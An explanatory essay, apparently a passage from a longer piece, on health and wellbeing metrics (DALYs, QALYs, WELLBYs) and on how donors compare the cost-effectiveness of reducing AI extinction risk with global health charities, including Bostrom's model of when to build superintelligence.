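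Foster himself gives the main reason to keep a measure of health anyway. A health service exists to improve health, other parts of government can look after income or loneliness, and people agree more about what good health is than about what makes a life go well. But a donor choosing between bednets and cash transfers can't leave income and loneliness to another department. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving count income as well as health, but this still leaves out all other benefits. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving conceded that this may be a blind spot, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), which records an online meeting of economists, charity evaluators and funders in March.

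Even within health, the coverage is patchy. Dean Jamison, who helped create the DALY, told the same meeting that he had looked at the 25 non-fatal conditions he considered most important. About half had no readily available figure for years lived with disability, and he found many of the existing figures "simply not sensible".

### Lives worse than death

QALYs give negative weights to health states that people say are worse than being dead. In the interviews behind the older British value set, a respondent who preferred death to ten years in some state was then asked to consider spending part of the ten years in that state, followed by the rest in full health. The interviewer varied the split until the respondent thought it exactly as bad as dying at once. If *x* is the number of years in full health, the weight is −*x* / (10 − *x*). A person who needs two years in full health to make up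 for eight in the state gives it a weight of −2/8, or −0.25.

The formula can produce enormous negative weights. If someone needs nine years and nine months of full health to make up for three months of misery, the formula gives the misery a weight of −39. The researchers rescaled all negative answers so that none could fall below −1, which turned −39 into −0.975. The worst state in the final value set scores −0.594.

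Researchers rescaled the scores because a few near −39 would otherwise have outweighed everyone else's. But the rescaling also discards information about how bad those respondents judged some health states to be. A person who would give up ten days of healthy life to avoid one day of agony values that day at −10, which the value set cannot represent.

Disability weights stop at 1, so a DALY can't represent a life worse than death. The usual justification is that the DALY measures how well people function, and nobody functions worse than a dead person. Foster points out the odd result that terminal cancer has a disability weight of 0.569 without pain relief and 0.540 with it. On these figures, a year of pain relief that doesn't lengthen life averts 0.029 DALYs, so a funder that pays at most $50 per DALY averted could spend no more than $1.45 on it.

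Lowering the bottom of the scale would not fix this on its own, because the public also puts the wrong states there. Lars Bernfort and colleagues (2018) looked at Swedes whose health counted as worse than death on the British value set, and found that 46% of them said they were at least "quite satisfied" with their lives.

### The WELLBY

The WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is based on how people rate their own lives. One WELLBY is one point on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year, so therapy that raises 100 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, proposed the unit to Open Philanthropy as a way to count benefits beyond health and income. The WELLBY gives mental health more weight than DALYs do.

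The WELLBY, a unit based on life satisfaction, addresses the complaints that weights come from people without the condition and that health is only part of life. But using it means assuming that people use the satisfaction scale in the same way, that a rise from 3 to 4 equals one from 7 to 8, and that satisfaction is the right thing to measure. Caspar Kaiser, the economist who chairs the Happier Lives Institute's board, told the Unjournal meeting that DALYs and QALYs raise similar concerns, and that people worry about them less because the units are older.

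Economists have made some progress in correcting for differences in how people use the scale. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues ask respondents to rate the same short story about an imaginary life. Someone who rates it higher than others do probably gives high numbers in general, so the researchers adjust that person's other answers. In their American data, the adjustment could change the estimated money value of having a job by a factor of five. According to the Unjournal's *About This Workshop*, its evaluators were fairly positive and thought the differences between people might be smaller than some had feared, but they wanted to know whether the method works in poor countries. Hickman had a more basic worry, that people who have just received help will give higher scores to please the researchers.

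### Why DALYs do not convert neatly into WELLBYs

To compare saving a life with improving one, an evaluator also has to choose the *neutral point*, the level of satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The value of an added year is the person's satisfaction minus the neutral point. If full health goes with a satisfaction of 8, and averting a DALY means gaining a year at that level, the exchange rate depends entirely on this choice:

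| Neutral point | WELLBYs per DALY | Saving 50 years of life at 8 | Saving 50 years of life at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 400 | 250 |
| 2 | 6 | 300 | 150 |
| 5 | 3 | 150 | 0 |

Raising someone's satisfaction by one point for a year is worth 1 WELLBY in every row. Saving the first life is therefore worth as much as 400 such improvements if the neutral point is 0 and 150 if it is 5. The last column shows the value of saving people who are less satisfied with their lives, including many of those whom global health charities help. With a neutral point of 5, saving them would have no value. Nobody knows the right neutral point, but the Unjournal's *Wellbeing Pivotal Questions* (2026) cites one small study that suggested about 2.

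No single exchange rate between disability weights and points of satisfaction would work for every condition, because the two measures rank conditions differently. Dupret and McGuire of the Happier Lives Institute used data on 16 conditions among Europeans over 45. They found that depression was associated with a loss of more than one point of satisfaction, while physical conditions with similar disability weights were associated with much smaller losses. A rate that suits arthritis would therefore undervalue treating depression.

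Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, uses both QALYs and DALYs. In *Measuring health*, it says it relies on DALYs to spot neglected diseases because no other measure covers so many conditions and countries, but prefers direct measures of wellbeing when it evaluates a charity. It distrusts some disability weights, such as those for dental disease. Most people in rich countries have had a cavity but not an untreated abscess, so survey respondents there may underestimate how bad an abscess is.

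Matt Lerner, who runs its research team, told the Unjournal meeting how this practice developed. In 2021 the team applied the disability weights for depression and found that its results depended on whether it chose the weight for mild, moderate or severe depression. It now converts DALYs to WELLBYs using income and lives saved. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling a person's income for a year is worth 2 WELLBYs, and that averting a death is worth either 100 such doublings or 50 DALYs. One DALY is then worth 2 × 100 / 50 = 4 WELLBYs. The method can omit an explicit neutral point only because the value it assigns to averting a death serves the same purpose.

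The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, organised a workshop on whether Founders Pledge should give $100,000 to group therapy for depressed women or to malaria prevention. Nine of the roughly 27 participants answered a survey afterwards. In The Unjournal's *Post-Workshop Survey Results* (2026), Hickman wrote that he had arrived thinking a DALY was worth 10 WELLBYs and now considered 4 to 7 a better starting point. If full health scores 8, that range puts the neutral point between 1 and 4. He also found the WELLBY's weights for different conditions more plausible than disability weights.

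Another participant thought that the attempts to reconcile the funders' methods had mostly failed. This person thought academics had spent the time on how people use the scale, which is already well researched, rather than on its neutral point and spacing, which would do more to change where money goes. Michael Plant, the Happier Lives Institute's founder, was the most enthusiastic respondent, but he had told the meeting that his approach had no solution for comparing improving lives with saving them. His institute is now discussing a collaboration with Jamison, whose commission for *The Lancet* is working on a DALY that better captures nonfatal illnesses.

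## Can they compare AI risk with global health?

A disaster that killed everyone would cost years of life, just as malaria does, so in principle the same arithmetic covers both. Some effective altruists think the likeliest such disaster would come from advanced AI that its makers could not control. To compare the work of preventing it with bednets, they use some version of this formula:

Cost per life-year = money spent ÷ (absolute fall in risk × number of people × years each would lose)

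The formula uses the absolute fall in risk. If a project cuts a 10% risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%, the figure to enter is 0.001, not 0.01. The formula counts plain life-years rather than QALYs, but this makes little difference. Even if the average person's health had a quality weight of only 0.5, the cost per QALY would be just double the cost per life-year.

Analysts first applied this method to other dangers. Jason Matheny estimated in 2007 that a defence against asteroids would cost $2.50 per life-year. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie supposed that spending $250 billion would make a pandemic that ends humanity 1% less likely. Their cost per life-year ranged from 13 cents to $1,600, depending on how likely such a pandemic was. The figures are so low because they include people not yet born. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted ten billion people in each of the next million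 years.

### Counting only people alive today

Many people doubt that unborn generations should count in this way. On a *person-affecting view*, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating happy people adds little or no value. In 2018 Gregory Lewis, a doctor who worked on biosecurity, estimated the value of preventing extinction on such a view.

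The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose about 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion life-years in all. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly, or 0.01% a year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion a year would cut the annual risk by a hundredth, or one in a million in absolute terms. The expected gain is a millionth of 247 billion life-years, or 247,000, at a cost of about $4,000 each.

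Lewis used ranges for his inputs instead of single numbers, and the cases in which the money achieves very little raise the average cost. His mean was $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. NICE would readily accept that price for a medicine, but the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

Other estimates were far lower. An earlier model from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, put the cost at £2 per QALY, though one of its creators later thought this was at least 10 to 100 times too low. In 2022, a rough comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum put the cost of saving a life by reducing AI risk at $375, against $4,500 for bednets. It was based on Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century and the assumption that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut that risk by a hundredth.

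All three estimates involve about the same number of people. Where they part is over how much safety a dollar buys:

| Estimate | Assumed cost of lowering the risk by one percentage point | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, single numbers | $10 trillion | $4,000 |
| Forum comparison, at 32.5 years per life | $30 billion | $12 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | £5 billion | £2 |

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers can count malaria deaths in villages with and without bednets, but they can't run a trial on extinction. The forum comparison took its $100 million figure from an old guess by 80,000 Hours, and its author had to decide whether the guess meant reducing the risk by a hundredth of its current level or by a whole percentage point.

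Comparing lives rather than years also favors AI risk, because bednets mostly save young children. A child under five in Kenya can expect to live about 68 more years, so $4,500 per life is about $66 per life-year. Counted in life-years, the advantage of AI work shrinks from twelvefold to less than sixfold. On these figures, AI work beats bednets as long as lowering the risk by a percentage point costs less than about $170 billion. 80,000 Hours has guessed that reducing extinction risk by the first percentage point might cost $10 billion and by the next more than $100 billion, so the answer may also change as the field grows.

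These calculations give a donor with person-affecting views a reason to take AI risk seriously, but not to be confident that reducing it is more cost-effective than fighting malaria. Anyone who thinks extinction is much more likely than Lewis did, or much easier to prevent, will estimate a lower cost than his, but they will be disagreeing with him about AI rather than ethics.

### Adding future generations

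On the *total view*, adding a happy life to the world counts as much as giving the same amount of happy life to someone who already exists. The number of people in the formula then becomes the number who could ever live, and the result depends almost entirely on that number.

SoGive, a British group that advises donors, treats £5,000 as a good price for saving a life. At that price, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth £4 billion if only the 8 billion people alive today count. If the future could hold 5 × 10^55 beings, the same reduction is worth £2.5 × 10^55, far more than all the money in the world, which is less than £10^14. SoGive adopted neither value. It based its tentative standard of £750 million on the median of what a handful of people interested in the subject had said they would pay, rather than on a count of life-years.

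In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view for the sake of argument and still finds the usual estimates of the value of reducing existential risk much too high. One mistake is to ignore background risk. Preventing a pandemic secures the next million years only if nothing else ends humanity in that time. Many *longtermists*, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, put the total risk at 15% to 20% this century. If it stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries (0.8^10) and almost no chance of surviving a hundred.

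Another mistake concerns who can reduce the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that their $250 billion would make pandemics less likely in every future century, whereas people today mostly control the risks of their own time. Thorstad recalculated the cost per life-year with each correction. For one of the three ways in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie had estimated the danger, they had found $18 to $50, and the corrected figures are these:

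| What the money reduces | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic risk in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| Pandemic risk in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Pessimism about the risks humanity faces weakens the case for reducing any one of them, because the others shorten the expected future that would be protected. This is awkward for longtermists, who often cite high risks as a reason to act.

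They usually reply that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low permanently. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one, the programme in the bottom row would cost roughly $30 to $80 per life-year, about as little as bednets. But the risk would have to fall a very long way and stay there for hundreds of thousands of years, and no one has the kind of evidence for this that supports a malaria estimate.

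Another objection is that, even if the future is vast, extinction need not be the only thing that affects it. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% disaster, since survivors could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) tested the assumption that the population would recover.

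They divide the share of all future lives that a disaster would destroy by the share of present lives it would destroy. For extinction, the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills a quarter of the population but the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to 0. If the population stays a quarter smaller permanently, the ratio is 1 again, and preventing that disaster is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

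Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children. In Thomas Malthus's theory, land and other resources limit the population, so it grows back. In a model where families aim for the size their society considers normal, survivors have no reason to make up the losses. The standard economic model of fertility, by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, doesn't guarantee a recovery either. If a disaster destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages and wealth per person stay the same, so parents make the same choices as before and the loss is permanent. By the same logic, a programme that saves lives and adds capital in proportion would enlarge every later generation.

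Alexandrie and Eden rightly urge considerable caution about their estimates. The estimates require the forces that determine family size to remain stable far into the future, though these have changed greatly in the last two centuries. The comparison also assumes that governments already divide their money so that an extra dollar spent on any danger would do equal good for living people. If governments neglect extinction more than ordinary disasters, there may still be cheap ways to prevent it, and preventing it could still deserve priority.

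### Separate budgets or a single scale

Open Philanthropy chose not to compare AI risk with global health in DALYs, and judged grants to reduce risks from AI and pandemics separately. Under its policy of *worldview diversification*, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016, it divides its money among several moral outlooks it finds plausible and spends each share on whatever looks best from that outlook. This prevents all the money from going to the outlook with the largest estimates of impact. Open Philanthropy still has to decide how large each share should be, and it can't use cost per DALY to do so.

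Rethink Priorities has tried to put different causes on a single scale, with a 2023 model that expressed results in DALYs averted per $1,000. In May 2026 it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among eight other funds, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund, three animal welfare funds and Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund.

The fund's common unit at launch was one year of human life. Rethink Priorities first estimates each fund's results in units suited to its cause. For health, these are life-years saved, years of disability averted and incomes doubled; for animals, years of suffering averted; and for catastrophes, expected life-years saved. It then applies a "worldview", which sets how much each kind of result is worth relative to the others, how much to discount each future period, and how to treat risk.

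The most direct recent comparison between AI safety and global health is an example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*. The example uses a worldview that gives no weight to animals and counts effects more than 500 years away at a tenth of their value. The middle column takes every estimate at face value. The last column gives less and less weight to the most favourable 2.5% of simulated outcomes, and none to the top 0.1%.

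| Fund | Score at face value | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics (Sentinel Bio) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| AI safety (Longview) | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| Global health (GiveWell) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Without discounting, the AI fund scores about 5 × 10^25 times as high as GiveWell, but it scores the lowest of the three options when the best outcomes are discounted. Its score becomes negative because the fund raises the risk of extinction in some simulations, and the sceptical setting discounts very good outcomes but not very bad ones. A donor who discounted both equally might get yet another result. GiveWell's score hardly changes because its best and worst outcomes differ little.

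The choice of where to give depends as much on how a donor combines the worldviews as on what each one values. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives the sceptical worldview 80% credence and the other 20%. If the donor splits the money in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor instead averages the scores, weighted by credence, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10^31 is still far more than 20,000.

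At launch the fund combined 14 worldviews by nine such methods, assuming a total budget of $200 million. One reader put the share for animal welfare at 46%, which staff at Rethink Priorities did not dispute. The reader wondered whether that made sense if AI was about to transform the world. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, a figure he had based on informal conversations with several people. Raising the cut to 90% would not move much more money to AI safety, because the cut also applies to pandemic and nuclear work, and because cautious worldviews weigh against projects with a low chance of success, whatever the alternatives are worth.

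Staff also acknowledged that the model largely assumes a time of perils, which Thorstad disputes. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the division of money among AI, pandemics and nuclear war is less certain than the rest, because it depends on each one's share of the total risk.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now uses a year lived with disability as the reference value of 1 and gives separate weights to life-years saved and life-years "enabled", meaning those of people born later. A donor with a person-affecting view can therefore set the second weight to zero without changing the first.

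### QALYs and the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses life-years to ask when, if ever, to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He counts only people who already exist. He compares them to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, since without superintelligence they will all die anyway, on average in about 40 years.

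If the launch went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the limit would be 33%. Doubling the quality of life afterwards would bring that second limit up to 67%.

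The 97% is fragile. Bostrom's later models discount future years by 3% a year and let each extra year add less value than the one before, using a typical rate from health economics. Applying those rates to the simple choice between launching now and never launching gives these limits:

| Assumptions, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
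| Extra years add less and less value | 93% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same discount, with life twice as good | 72% |

The result depends mostly on discounting. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much.

Bostrom is mainly interested in how long to wait before a launch. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk, but about 170,000 people die every day of the delay. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He expects the fastest progress once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and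 then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

One critic pointed out that the first sum treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no one to have descendants. The problem also arises at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the undiscounted model recommends launching after about nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

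Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results were the same. That distinction is reasonable, but a total of expected life-years can't reflect it, because the total is the same whether everyone shares a risk or some people die for the rest. Adding quality weights doesn't change that.

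Bostrom deliberately leaves out future people, deferring them to later work. Including them could reverse his advice. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even very long delays to new technology can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk.
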